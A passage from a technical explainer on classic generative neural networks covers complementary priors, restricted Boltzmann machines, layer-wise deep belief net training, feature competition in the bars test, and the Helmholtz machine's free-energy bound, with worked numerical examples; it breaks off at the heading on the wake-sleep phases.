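The prior couples the causes by +1.88, so each has a probability of 0.47 if the other is on and 0.12 if it is off. Once the pixel is on, all four combinations of the causes are equally probable, so each cause has a probability of 0.5 whether the other is on or off. If the pixel is off, each has a probability of 0.018, again regardless of the other.

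This works because a sigmoid pixel creates the same coupling whether it is on or off. A prior cannot depend on the data, so it can cancel only a coupling that is the same for all data. Hinton and colleagues proved which likelihoods allow a complementary prior, assuming that every combination of states has nonzero probability. The log likelihood may include one term that depends on all the causes but not on the data, and every other term must involve at most one cause. Noisy-OR does not meet this condition, because a pixel couples its causes only when it is on.

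### Restricted Boltzmann machines and infinite networks

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a Boltzmann machine with one hidden layer and no connections within a layer. It gives a combined state of data and causes the probability

P(v, h) ∝ exp(Σ_c b_c v_c + Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ + Σ_c Σᵢ w_cᵢ v_c hᵢ)

Summing this over all possible data gives one factor of 1 + exp(x_c) for each pixel, so the distribution over h is the complementary prior above. Given h, the data are distributed as in an ordinary sigmoid layer. A restricted Boltzmann machine is therefore a sigmoid belief network with one hidden layer and a complementary prior instead of an independent one.

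A directed network can produce the same prior if it has enough layers. In the one-pixel example, a single shared parent is enough. This parent is on with probability 0.343 and connects to each cause with a weight of 4, the same weight that connects each cause to the pixel. With a bias of −4, each cause is on with probability 0.5 when the parent is on and 0.018 when it is off, which gives exactly the prior in the table. With several pixels, the network needs one such parent per pixel. The parents must have the right dependencies among them, so they need another layer above them, which needs another layer in turn, without end.

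The result is an infinite network whose layers alternate between copies of the visible units and copies of the hidden units, labelled V₀, H₀, V₁, H₁ and so on from the bottom up. Every pair of neighbouring layers uses the same weights. Hinton and colleagues showed that this network is equivalent to a restricted Boltzmann machine by considering how one samples from the machine. The sampler redraws all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeats until the distribution settles. If we treat each update as a new layer, the sequence is a top-down pass through the infinite network. In practice, the pass only has to start deep enough for the sampler to settle before it reaches V₀.

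The equivalence also simplifies learning. For a directed weight, Neal's rule multiplies the state of the parent by the child's actual state minus its predicted probability. In the infinite network, the posterior for V₁ given H₀ is the same as the prediction that H₀ makes for V₀, so a sampled state in V₁ can replace the predicted probability. Since all the layers share one set of weights, the gradient for a weight is a sum over layers:

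⟨h⁰(v⁰ − v¹)⟩ + ⟨v¹(h⁰ − h¹)⟩ + ⟨h¹(v¹ − v²)⟩ + …

The superscripts number the layers, and the brackets denote averages over samples. Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving ⟨v⁰h⁰⟩ − ⟨v^∞h^∞⟩, which is the usual learning rule for a Boltzmann machine. A faster method called contrastive divergence runs the sampler for only a few steps, which is equivalent to ignoring the terms from the higher layers. When the weights are small, the samples quickly become almost independent of the original image, and the ignored terms average nearly to zero.

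### Learning one layer at a time

Hinton (2007), in *Deep Belief Nets*, gives several reasons why sigmoid belief networks are usually hard to train layer by layer. Learning the first layer of weights requires the posterior over the first hidden layer, and explaining away complicates that posterior. The posterior also depends on the prior, which comes from all the higher weights, and computing it requires a sum over every state of the higher units. Ignoring the higher layers leaves an independent prior, which does nothing to reduce explaining away.

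The infinite network avoids these problems by assuming that the higher layers exist and share the first layer's weights. Hinton and colleagues derived this procedure from it:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the images.
2. Freeze its weights and use them in reverse to infer the states of the hidden units for each image.
3. Train another restricted Boltzmann machine with those hidden states as its data. Its weights start at the frozen values but are now free to change.
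4. Repeat for as many layers as desired.

The finished network has symmetric connections only between its top two layers. All the lower connections point downwards, as in a sigmoid belief network.

The second machine has something to learn because the inferred hidden states are independent only for a given image. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues give an example in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* with two images and four hidden units. The units are on with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for the second. Averaged over the images, each unit is on with probability 0.5, so independent units would produce the pattern on, on, off, off with probability 0.0625. Its actual probability is 0.328. (The slides give 0.215 because they use a wrong value for 0.9⁴.) The first two units are coupled by +3.03 nats, exactly as in the shared-parent example,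 with the choice of image acting as the parent. A unit in the next layer can learn to act as the parent instead.

In a directed network with an independent prior, by contrast, the posterior for each image is not factorial, but the average posterior over images is, provided that the model generated those images. Training such a layer on real images therefore pushes it to make the average posterior factorial in a single step. Hinton argues that this is too difficult and leads to a bad compromise, with no guarantee that the resulting hidden states are easier to model than the images.

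To show that adding a layer helps, Hinton and colleagues used a lower bound on the log probability of an image. For any distribution Q over the hidden units,

log P(v) ≥ Σ Q(h | v) [log P(h) + log P(v | h)] − Σ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

The two sides differ by the KL divergence from Q to the true posterior. While all the layers share the same weights, the bottom-up pass gives the true posterior, so the difference is zero. Step 2 freezes Q(h | v) and P(v | h), so training the higher layers changes only P(h). Making the inferred hidden states more probable under the new prior therefore raises the bound. The log probability may later fall while the bound rises, but it cannot fall below its value when step 2 began.

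This guarantee applies only to the average over images. It requires full maximum-likelihood learning, and the layers must be of equal size so that each new machine can start from the previous weights. The lecture slides say the proof "only applies to unreal cases". In practice, Hinton and colleagues trained with contrastive divergence, which removes the guarantee, and used layers of different sizes.

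### After the weights are untied

Once the higher weights change, the prior no longer contains the factors that exactly cancel explaining away. In the one-pixel example, suppose that the pixel is on in 70% of images but the frozen machine gives it a probability of only 34.3%. (A fully trained machine would fit a single pixel perfectly, so the poor fit represents the errors that remain with real images.) The best prior that higher layers could learn for the frozen hidden states is their distribution averaged over the images. This prior couples the two causes by +0.92 instead of the +1.88 needed for exact cancellation, so a coupling of −0.96 remains once the pixel is observed.

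If the pixel is on, the true posterior probability is now 0.10 for "neither", 0.29 for each single cause and 0.32 for "both". The frozen bottom-up pass still gives each combination 0.25. But the model now gives the pixel a 54.8% probability of being on, much closer to the truth. The average log probability of an image rises from −0.875 to −0.660 nats. The bound, which was exact before the change, rises only to −0.731, and the gap of 0.072 nats comes from the inaccurate inference.

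Hinton and colleagues describe the frozen inference in such networks as "still pretty good" and point out that the gain from the better prior always exceeds the loss from the looser bound. This result only compares the new model with the one before the weights changed, and the gap between the bound and the true log probability may still be large. Murray and Salakhutdinov's *Evaluating probabilities under high-dimensional latent variable models* introduced a sampling method for estimating the probability that models such as deep belief nets assign to data. In some of their examples, the estimates were substantially higher than simple variational bounds, even though the method tends to underestimate log probability. The bottom-up inference also remains tied to the original weights, so Hinton and colleagues followed the layer-by-layer training with a slower stage in which separate recognition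 and generative weights could adjust to the layers above.

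## What competition does to the features a network learns

The causes that turn on for an image also have their weights changed most by it, so competition between causes affects what each hidden unit learns. The clearest tests use artificial images made of known parts, because researchers can then check whether each unit represents one part.

### Credit for what is still unexplained

Neal's learning rule changes the weight from hidden unit i to pixel c in proportion to

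⟨hᵢ (v_c − p_c)⟩

Here v_c is the pixel's state, p_c is the probability that the pixel is on given all the active causes, and the brackets denote an average over the posterior. A unit's weights change only when the unit is on, and only to the extent that the active causes together still mispredict the pixel.

The earlier pixel had a bias of −2 and two causes with weights of 4. When the pixel is on and one cause is active, the remaining error is 0.119. When both are active, the error is 0.002, so neither weight changes much. Competition also makes the second cause unlikely to be active. In the earlier example with ten such pixels, its probability is only 0.02 if the first cause is active. Together, these effects make the average change in the second cause's weights about 2,000 times smaller than the change in the first cause's.

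Two units with identical weights and biases receive the same average change, so they would stay identical in an exact calculation, but this balance is unstable. Suppose half the images have five left-hand pixels on and the other half have five right-hand pixels on. Every pixel has a bias of −2, and competition is strong enough that exactly one of two units is on for each image. The first unit has weights of 2.1 to the left-hand pixels and 1.9 to the right-hand ones, and the second unit has the reverse. For a left-hand image, the first unit's small advantages over the ten pixels add up to 1 nat, so it is on 73% of the time. Its weights to the left-hand pixels therefore rise and its weights to the right-hand pixels fall. Once they reach 2.3 and 1.7, it is on for 95% of left-hand images. In Neal's experiments, all the weights started at zero, and random sampling created the first small differences.

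Units trained separately, each with its own prediction of the image and its own error, would have no such reason to learn different features. They would all have the same task, and if one unit learned to predict left-hand images well, the other units' errors would not change. Units that started with similar weights would tend to end up as copies. Sharing a prediction without competing is also not enough to make units differ. If two units are always on together, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 4 and 4 fit the data exactly as well as weights of 7 and 1.

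### The bars test

In 1990 Földiák designed a test that became a standard benchmark for this kind of learning. Each image is an 8 × 8 grid with 16 possible lines, one for each row and column. Each line is black with probability 1/8, independently of the others, and a pixel where two black lines cross is no darker than any other black pixel. The network receives only the images, and ideally it ends up with 16 hidden units that each represent a different line.

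A model that explains each image by a single cause needs a separate cause for every combination of lines. Images have two lines on average, and only 27% have exactly one. The model would need 137 causes to cover every image with at most two lines (including the blank image), and those images make up 68% of the data. Covering every image would take about 65,000 causes, whereas a model that can combine causes needs only 16.

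According to Saund, Földiák and later Zemel obtained suitable features by encouraging only a few hidden units to be active at once. Saund thought it was wrong to build in the assumption that few units are active, since it may not hold for the data. He made a second set of images in which each line is present with probability 0.625, so an average image has 10 of the 16 lines and 86% of its pixels black. His noisy-OR network found all 16 lines in both sets, using 2,000 images for the denser one.

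The denser set shows that a network doesn't always need images with only a few causes. About nine in ten sets of 2,000 such images would contain no image with fewer than three lines. White pixels carry most of the information, because each one rules out both lines that pass through it. If a row's line is absent, all eight of its pixels are black by chance only 2% of the time.

Saund's other noisy-OR experiment used images of random curves, whose true parts are less clearly defined. With 500 images and 30 hidden units, the network learned short curve fragments, which were similar whether each image contained one curve or several.

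### Errors that cancel

Saund objected to adding influences before a sigmoid because one cause can mask another's wrong prediction. The credit rule shows why training leaves such wrong predictions in place. Suppose a pixel with a bias of 0 is on, and two active causes have weights of 8 and −4 to it. The total input is 4, so the pixel's predicted probability of being on is 0.982 and the remaining error is 0.018. Because the error is so small, the second cause's weight hardly changes, even though that cause alone would have given the pixel a probability of only 0.018 of being on.

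To demonstrate the problem, Saund used nine images of 121 pixels. Each had one black rectangle in one of three positions on the left and another in one of three positions on the right. The natural description has six causes, one for each position on each side. Principal components analysis, which represents an image as the average image plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns, reproduced all nine images perfectly with four patterns, but those patterns did not show that the two sides vary independently. Saund reports similar results for a restricted Boltzmann machine (then called a Harmonium) and for a feedforward network with sigmoid units. His own voting rule found the six causes after seven training iterations from random weights. It also worked when 10% of the pixels in the training images had the wrong colour. When he applied it to images of the 26 lower-case letters, about 15 hidden units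 learned ascenders, descenders and circles.

This comparison is weaker evidence against sigmoid belief networks than it may appear, because it changes both the combination rule and whether hidden units compete during inference, and so cannot separate their effects. In all three methods that failed, a hidden unit's activity depends only on the image, whereas Saund's method optimises the activities jointly. Saund did not test a sigmoid belief network with accurate inference, which has competition as well as the sum he criticised.

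### Noisy-OR and local maxima

Neal had much less success with noisy-OR than Saund did. In some of his experiments, the networks often got stuck at a local maximum, where no small change in the weights improves the fit, or at a point where the gradient was almost zero. He tried 20 times to train a noisy-OR network with two hidden units to compute exclusive-or, in which the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on, and succeeded only once.

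Neal also trained networks on 250 cases from a mixture of four distributions over nine binary attributes. The score was the average negative log probability of a training case, so lower was better, and the true distribution scored 7.87 bits. Sigmoid belief networks reached between 7.72 and 7.82 bits within 200 passes through the data. They beat the true distribution because they partly fitted chance features of the 250 cases. Noisy-OR networks had trouble getting below 8 bits, even in far longer runs at a lower learning rate, but they performed well on a distribution that was naturally of noisy-OR form.

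Saund reduced the problem of local optima by adding hidden units one at a time. At each step he found the unit most responsible for the remaining error, split it in two and changed each copy slightly. The copies can then separate like the near-identical units in the left-and-right example, and they start where there is still error to reduce.

### Inhibition between overlapping features

In the networks described so far, inferring a unit's state requires information about what its rivals contribute to each pixel. Hinton and Ghahramani (1997), in *Generative models for discovering sparse distributed representations*, used lateral connections, which join units in the same layer, to perform this inference correctly. Each unit in their networks, called rectified Gaussian belief nets, draws a value from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the layer above, then outputs that value if it is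 positive and zero otherwise. Unlike a binary unit, it can therefore be off or active to any degree.

Ghahramani and Hinton, in *Hierarchical Non-linear Factor Analysis and Topographic Maps*, explain how the lateral connections work, and credit the idea to Lee and Seung. If the noise on each pixel has a variance of 1, the negative log probability of the image given the hidden activities is, apart from a constant,

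½ Σ_c (v_c − Σᵢ w_cᵢ hᵢ)²

Multiplying out the square gives the term hᵢhⱼ Σ_c w_cᵢ w_cⱼ for each pair of hidden units i and j. The sum measures how much the two features overlap. A lateral connection whose strength is the negative of this overlap therefore accounts for the whole effect of one unit on the other.

Suppose each hidden unit represents one bar across a 6 × 6 grid, with weights of 1 to its six pixels. Units for parallel bars share no pixels, so the connection between them is 0. Units for a horizontal and a vertical bar share one pixel and have a connection of −1. Two units for the same bar share six pixels and have a connection of −6. If that bar appears with an intensity of 1, each unit receives an input of 6 from the pixels. Once one has an activity of 1, it sends −6 to the other, whose net input is then 0. The lateral connections in effect subtract what other units already explain,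 so each unit responds to the remaining error, which also drives the learning rule. In a sigmoid belief network, fixed pairwise connections cannot do this exactly, because the coupling between two causes depends on which other causes are active.

Ghahramani and Hinton trained such a network on simplified stereo images, in which random dots lay on a surface at one of two depths. The depth determined which way the dots shifted between the left-eye and right-eye images. Half of the 64 units in the first hidden layer learned to detect local shifts in one direction, and half learned to detect local shifts in the other. The single unit in the top layer identified the depth correctly for 99% of the images. Ghahramani and Hinton had built the choice between two alternatives into that unit by making it saturate at both 0 and 1, but the training images had no depth labels.

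They also point out that the available connections limit which features can overlap. If units far apart in a layer have no lateral connection, neither can adjust for what the other explains, so inference is wrong unless their features have an overlap of zero. When all the weights are positive, the features therefore cannot share any pixels.

In *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, Frey and Hinton (1998) tested whether inference has to represent the full dependence between causes. They used 1,000 images of 6 × 6 pixels, each containing only horizontal or only vertical bars. Each bar of the chosen orientation appeared with probability 0.3 and had a random intensity between 0 and 5. For every image, they fitted a distribution with independent hidden units, adjusting its means and variances to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Such a distribution cannot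 represent "one or the other but not both", but the best setting for one unit still depends on the settings of other units, so the units compete while the distribution is being fitted.

With 16 rectified units in the middle layer, the network learned the individual bars, and more clearly when the images contained noise. With binary units it did not extract them properly from either noisy or noise-free images. On the noise-free images, the lower bound on the log probability was 27.4 nats with rectified units and −48.3 with binary ones. (The log probability can be positive because it is the logarithm of a density.) A binary unit has only one level of activity when it is on, so it is poorly suited to bars of varying intensity. Frey and Hinton also trained rectified units with Gibbs sampling, which does not assume independence. On the noise-free images, Gibbs sampling produced less clear features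 than the independent approximation did in roughly the same computing time. In this test, the type of unit mattered more than whether inference could represent the dependence, but this was one simple problem in which bars in the same image never crossed.

### How often the true causes come out

Most of these experiments show what a network learned in a successful run but give little information about how often runs succeed. Lücke and Sahani measured the success rate of their maximum rule on a smaller bars test, with 500 images of 5 × 5 pixels and ten bars that each appeared with probability 0.2. They counted a run as successful if each bar, shown alone, produced the strongest response in a different hidden unit.

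They tested three approximate learning methods. The first evaluates explanations with up to three active causes and learns how common each cause is. The second is limited to explanations with at most two active causes and keeps their prior probability fixed. The third is a neural network version of the second that updates its weights after every image, with added noise. The table gives their results for noiseless images and ten hidden units, along with figures they collected from earlier publications. LOCOCODE, GeneRec and backpropagation are neural network methods that do not use an explicit generative model.

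| Method | Runs that found all ten bars |
|---|---|
| Maximum rule, neural network version | over 99% |
| Maximum rule, up to two causes | 96% |
| LOCOCODE | 96% |
| Maximum rule, up to three causes | 81% |
| Adding odds (Dayan and Zemel) | 69% |
| GeneRec | 60% |
| Noisy-OR (Saund) | 27% |
| Backpropagation | 10% |

The three combination rules rank in order of competitiveness, with noisy-OR lowest, adding odds in the middle and the maximum highest. But this is poor evidence that the rule itself is responsible, because the figure for Dayan and Zemel's rule comes from training on images without crossing bars, and the learning procedures differed in many other ways. Lücke and Sahani's methods, which share one rule, range from 81% to over 99%. All three also used a form of annealing to avoid poor solutions.

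In a common failure of the first method, two units represented the same bar while a third represented a faint combination of two others. Competition had not separated the duplicates, even though two bars lacked units of their own. With two spare hidden units, making 12 for the ten bars, all three methods succeeded in all 100 runs.

A harder version of the test had 16 bars, each two pixels wide, on a 9 × 9 grid, so that neighbouring parallel bars overlapped. The first two methods found every bar in all 25 runs, and the neural network version missed one bar in one run. Of ten other algorithms that Spratling had tested on these images, only non-negative sparse coding did as well. That algorithm adds the contributions of its causes and favours explanations with little total activity, so a method can find the bars without using the maximum rule, even when the data follow that rule.

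Lücke and Sahani's methods depend heavily on images with few causes. The neural network version divides the support for each single cause by the total support for all single causes and all pairs, so if a pair explains an image much better than any one cause can, every unit's activity is small and the weights change little. The network therefore learns mainly from images that one cause explains well. All the methods failed to learn the individual bars when Lücke and Sahani removed every image with fewer than three bars. When they removed only the images with fewer than two bars, the first method still succeeded in 37 of 100 runs without noise and 69 of 100 with noise.

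Saund's network learned from images with ten lines on average, so these approximations probably caused the failure, rather than a general lack of information in crowded images. Lücke and Sahani's methods could also learn from crowded images, as long as the data included some sparse ones. On 1,000 images with an average of four out of 16 bars each, the three methods succeeded in 80%, 76% and 100% of runs.

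They also tested the methods on recordings of six speech sounds, mixed together about two at a time. In a spectrogram, which shows the power at each frequency over time, the loudest source at each point largely determines the value, so the maximum rule fits fairly well. The first method recovered all six sounds in 21 of 25 runs, and the other two did so in every run.

### Distinct features and meaningful ones

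The bars and speech sounds are favourable cases because the data come from a small set of separate causes that combine roughly as the model assumes. For natural images, there is no list of true causes to compare with the learned features. Lücke and Sahani trained 50 hidden units on small patches from a photograph of grass. Many units learned shapes like blades or stems, while others learned diffuse patterns that might represent background noise. Even on artificial data, spare units in their first method often learned combinations of causes, although the model gave these combinations a low prior probability.

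Neal warned that hidden units need not mean anything to people, and this applies even when the units compete. They may interact in ways that help with a task but don't match the concepts people normally use for it. The learning rule adjusts the weights only to fit the data better. Neal judged his own networks by log probability and by how well they predicted a missing attribute, and a network can do well on both without having one unit for each component of the mixture. He suggested that arranging the network to match a causal view, for example with hidden diseases above observed symptoms, might make the result easier to interpret.

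Competition does not even determine whether a unit represents the presence of something or its absence. For example, a unit in a sigmoid belief network might be on when a bar is present, with weights of 4 to pixels whose biases are −2. In another network, the unit might be on when the bar is absent, with weights of −4 to pixels whose biases are +2. If the unit's own bias also changes sign, each image has the same probability under both networks, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Noisy-OR with only positive weights rules out the second version because a cause can then only turn pixels on, which makes its features easier to interpret.

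## The Helmholtz machine and its recognition network

Neal's learning rule averages over the posterior for every training image, so it needs that posterior or a usable substitute. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) trained a second network to supply a substitute in a single bottom-up pass. The substitute is inexact, but it gives a bound on the log probability of the data, and learning can improve the bound.

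### Too many explanations

A network with many hidden causes can generate the same image in exponentially many ways, and the probability of the image is a sum over all of them. *Varieties of Helmholtz Machine* describes two kinds of model in which one can compute this sum exactly. In a mixture model, only one cause is responsible for each image, so the number of terms grows linearly with the number of causes. In factor analysis, the hidden units are linear and the noise is Gaussian, so the sum becomes an integral with a known solution. Both are too limited here, because a mixture model cannot combine causes and several layers of linear units can represent only what one layer can.

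Gibbs sampling works for any sigmoid belief network, but it is hard to tell when the sampler has run long enough. Dayan and Hinton expected existing sampling methods to be too slow for complicated models, both during learning and when inferring the causes of a new image afterwards. They therefore looked for an approximation whose error they could bound.

### The free energy

The bound follows from Bayes' rule. For any setting h of the hidden units, P(v) = P(h, v) / P(h | v). Take logarithms and average both sides over any distribution Q(h | v). The left side does not depend on h, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

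log P(v) = Σ Q(h | v) log P(h, v) − Σ Q(h | v) log P(h | v)

Now define the free energy as

F = −Σ Q(h | v) log P(h, v) + Σ Q(h | v) log Q(h | v)

Substituting this into the previous line gives

F = −log P(v) + KL(Q(h | v) ‖ P(h | v))

F exceeds the negative log probability of the image by the divergence from Q to the posterior. This divergence is never negative, so F is an upper bound, and the two quantities are equal when Q equals the posterior. The same bound, with its sign reversed, justified adding layers to a deep belief net.

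F is useful because it is defined without the posterior. It depends only on P(h, v), which is a single product over the units, and Q, which the designer can choose. If Q is easy to sample, a few draws of h give an unbiased estimate of F.

Frey, Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes*, give a small example in terms of code length. A hidden unit with a bias of 0 has two pixels below it. The pixels are on with probabilities 0.5 and 0.75 if the hidden unit is on, and 0.25 and 0.5 if it is off. If the first pixel is on and the second is off, sending the hidden state and then the pixels takes 4 bits whichever hidden state the sender uses (1 + 1 + 2 bits for "on", 1 + 2 + 1 for "off"). But the image has probability 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, so an ideal code for it takes only 3 bits. The table shows the free energy for three choices of Q.

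| Q(hidden unit on) | Average length, bits | Entropy of Q, bits | Free energy, bits | KL divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.47 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The entropy, −Σ Q log Q, measures how much random choice Q contains. We subtract it because a sender can recover those bits. Suppose the sender also has an unrelated message to transmit, already compressed into random-looking bits, and uses its next bit to choose between "on" and "off". The receiver decodes the image, works out the same Q from it, and recovers the extra bit from the hidden state the sender used. The image therefore takes a net 4 − 1 = 3 bits. Always choosing the shortest description, as in the earlier account of code length, loses this saving whenever several descriptions are about equally short.

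The Helmholtz machine takes its name from the Helmholtz free energy in physics. If −log P(h, v) is the energy of a setting h, F has the form of this free energy at a temperature of 1, and the Boltzmann distribution, which here is the posterior, minimises it. Helmholtz also argued that perception uses generative models. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, call this a "curious coincidence" and apply the term "Helmholtz machine" to any neural network that fits a generative model by minimising this free energy.

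If Q is unrestricted, one can alternate between setting Q to the exact posterior and improving the generative weights with Q fixed. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and a complete round of it never lowers the log probability of the data. If Q must come from a simpler family, the same alternation still lowers the free energy, but the log probability may fall.

### A first test with factorial codes

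Hinton and Zemel used a factorial Q in this way before the Helmholtz machine, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*. Their network had four groups of six hidden units, with exactly one unit active in each group, so it could describe an image by any of 6⁴ = 1,296 codes. The exact posterior assigns a separate probability to every code, whereas the recognition weights produced 24 probabilities, six for each of four independent distributions.

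The training data were 200 images, each 8 × 12 pixels, of smooth curves drawn through five control points at random heights. Each group learned to represent the height of the curve between one pair of neighbouring control points. Encoding a new image took about 25 bits, 7 for the code and 18 for the remaining errors. A network with all 24 units in a single group, which could use only one unit per image, took 40 bits.

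Hinton and Zemel used linear output units and a squared-error cost, so they could calculate the average cost under Q exactly from the units' probabilities, and their free energy was a true upper bound. The average cost cannot be calculated this way in networks with several layers of non-linear units.

### Two sets of weights

A Helmholtz machine has several layers of binary units and two sets of connections between neighbouring layers. The top-down connections form the generative model, usually a sigmoid belief network. The bottom-up connections form the recognition network, in which unit j is on with probability

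qⱼ = σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ rᵢⱼ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the state of unit i in the layer below, rᵢⱼ is the recognition weight from i to j, and cⱼ is the unit's recognition bias. To infer the causes of an image, one draws states for the first hidden layer from these probabilities, then uses those states to draw the second layer, and so on upwards. One pass gives an exact sample from Q. The same recognition weights serve every image, an arrangement now known as amortized inference: the expensive work happens once, during training, and each new image then needs only one pass.

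Using the generative weights in reverse for recognition, as in a restricted Boltzmann machine, would not work here without a complementary prior. Separate recognition weights can take whatever values make Q closest to the posterior overall.

Under the recognition distribution Q, the units in a layer are independent given the layer below, so a layer of 16 binary units needs only 16 probabilities for each input instead of the 65,535 that a general distribution would need.

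Frey and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, top-layer units can still be far from independent given the image, because they share a random layer beneath them. If an image leaves one unit in the first hidden layer on half the time, that unit can couple two units above it, just as the shared parent coupled its two causes in the earlier example. With the same probabilities, both upper units are on together 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. Units in the first hidden layer are always independent given the image, because only the fixed image is beneath them.

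### The deterministic version

Once Q has this form, the free energy is an average, over the sampled states, of a sum with one term per unit:

qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) log[(1 − qᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the probability that unit i is on under the top-down generative model, and qᵢ is the probability under the bottom-up recognition network. Each term is the divergence between these two predictions for one unit. For a pixel, qᵢ is the observed value, so the term reduces to the negative log probability of that value under the generative model.

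Minimising this sum is difficult because changing a recognition weight in a lower layer alters the states that the network samples, and therefore the probabilities in every layer above. Sampling gives an estimate of the gradient, but Hinton, Dayan, Frey and Neal note that the estimate gets noisier as the network grows. Dayan and Hinton attribute the noise to how little information reaches each recognition weight. The effect of all the higher layers is reduced to a single number, their contribution to the free energy.

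Dayan and colleagues avoided sampling altogether. In their deterministic Helmholtz machine, each recognition unit passes on its probability qᵢ instead of a random state of 0 or 1, and the generative probabilities are likewise functions of these mean activities. The free energy then becomes a smooth function of all the weights. The recognition network has no loops, so backpropagation gives exact derivatives, and standard optimisation methods can use them. The derivatives are exact, however, for an approximate objective. (The stochastic version keeps the random states and trains the two sets of weights in alternating phases.)

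Because it uses mean activities, the deterministic Q is factorial over the whole network and leaves out dependence between layers. In the example with two upper units, the lower unit would pass on 0.5 every time. Each upper unit would receive an input halfway between its two possible values and turn on with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so both would be on with probability 25% instead of 41%.

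Dayan and Hinton identify a second weakness: the quantity the machine minimises is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on an image's negative log probability. Suppose a hidden unit with a bias of 0 controls two pixels, each with a bias of −4 and a weight of 8. The pixels are nearly always both on or both off, and an image with only the first one on has a probability of 0.018, or a negative log probability of 4.04 nats. The hidden unit is equally likely to be on or off given this image, so q = 0.5 is exactly right. But putting a mean activity of 0.5 into the sigmoid gives each pixel an input of 0 and a probability of 0.5, which neither state of the hidden unit would produce. The apparent free energy is then only 1.39 nats, whereas a true upper bound would be at least 4.04.

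Approximating the average log probability under the generative model can break the bound, whereas a poor choice of Q only loosens it, since the bound holds for every Q. The bound can fail even with noisy-OR, where inserting the mean activities of independent causes gives the correct mean probability that a pixel is on. This is because the free energy contains the mean of a logarithm, which is smaller than the logarithm of the mean. Dayan and Hinton note that more careful approximations, like those Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan developed, could restore the bound.

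### The shifter

Dayan and colleagues tested the deterministic machine on images with four rows of eight pixels. Each image contained a random pattern, in which each pixel was on with probability 0.2, and a copy of that pattern shifted left or right. The machine received no information about the direction of the shift. The problem is related to stereo vision, where the two eyes receive shifted views of the same surface. Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, had earlier trained modules that received separate but related parts of the input to discover such common causes without a teacher.

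A smaller version of the task shows why it needs more than one hidden layer. In this version, each image has a bottom row of eight pixels and a top row that copies it one place to the left or right, wrapping around at the edges. The eight right-shifted images with one dot in each row together turn on every pixel exactly once, and so do the eight left-shifted ones. Therefore, no weighted sum of the pixels can be higher for all right-shifted images than for all left-shifted ones. The network first has to detect local combinations, such as a dot at position 3 in the bottom row and position 4 in the top row, and then combine them to determine the direction.

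The deterministic Helmholtz machine learned hidden units of this kind, each tuned to a particular shift. It captured most of the structure of the process that generated the images.

It did so only after Dayan and colleagues replaced the sigmoid generative units, which had not worked well on these images. They adopted the more competitive rule of Dayan and Zemel, which adds the odds contributed by active causes. Saund's objection to sigmoid units suggests a likely reason this helped. In the smaller version of the task, one sigmoid unit could respond to a dot at position 3 in the bottom row by turning on both positions 2 and 4 in the top row, and another unit could turn off whichever was wrong. Together they would produce the correct image, although neither unit represented a shift. When odds add, no cause can turn a pixel off, so a unit that predicts both positions is wrong about one of them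 on most images, and learning can correct the error.

This success therefore came partly from the combination rule. The competitive rule also needed its own approximation for mean activities, which Dayan and Hinton give as a product of two factors. One comes from inserting the mean activities into the formula for the odds, and the other is the noisy-OR probability that at least one cause turns the pixel on.

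### Inhibitory side lobes

The recognition weights of the shift-tuned units often had inhibitory side lobes, meaning negative weights from pixels around the favoured pattern. Dayan and colleagues explained that these lobes prevent incorrect recognition. The generative weights to the pixels had no such lobes because the competitive rule allows only positive weights.

The smaller task shows what the negative weights contribute. One unit represents a dot that moves right from position 3 in the bottom row to position 4 in the top row. If both of those pixels are on, the probability of a right shift is 0.83. The alternative is that the image shifted left and the dot in the top row came from a second dot, at position 5 in the bottom row. In that case, position 5 in the bottom row and position 2 in the top row would also have to be on. If they are, the probability of a right shift falls to 0.17,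 even though the unit's own two pixels have not changed. The unit's generative weights to the other two pixels can be zero, because a dot moving from 3 to 4 does not affect them. In the recognition network, though, those two pixels should count against the unit when both are on, because together they are evidence of a left shift.

Some of the effect of explaining away can appear in a network whose units are independent. If a rival cause leaves its own traces in the image, negative recognition weights from those pixels can substitute for inhibition from the rival. In Gibbs sampling, a cause's log odds depend on the actual states of its rivals, whereas a recognition unit learns the log odds given the image alone, averaged over the rivals' possible states. The side lobes make that average more accurate.

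They do not help with images that either direction could have produced. In the smaller task, one such image has positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 on in the bottom row and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on in the top row. The correct posterior has two explanations, one with four right-shift units on and one with four left-shift units on, each with probability 0.5. For each unit separately, a recognition network can at best match its probability of 0.5, but if all eight units are then sampled independently, only 2 of the 256 possible combinations are correct explanations. No recognition weights, positive or negative, can change this, because every unit receives the same pixels and none receives the outcome of another unit's sampling. Dayan and Hinton make the same point with a two-cause example much like the earthquake and the truck.

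Such images make up about 0.13% of the smaller task. Another 17% are blank, which leaves the direction uncertain without making the local units depend on one another. In every other image, the pixels completely determine the direction and the state of every local unit, so the exact posterior over those units is factorial. If the full shifter is similar, it tests whether the machine can discover a hierarchy of causes but is a weak test of the assumption that the units in a layer are independent.

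## The wake-sleep algorithm, step by step

Hinton, Dayan, Frey and Neal trained the stochastic Helmholtz machine by letting each of its two networks supply the other with training examples.

Frey and colleagues explain the idea with computer graphics. Suppose a graphics program picks scenes at random and draws them. The causes of each image are known, so the program can train a vision network to recover causes from images. A vision network that already works can also train a graphics network, because it supplies a set of causes for every real image. Frey and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to start with two poor networks and let each improve the other.

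### The two phases

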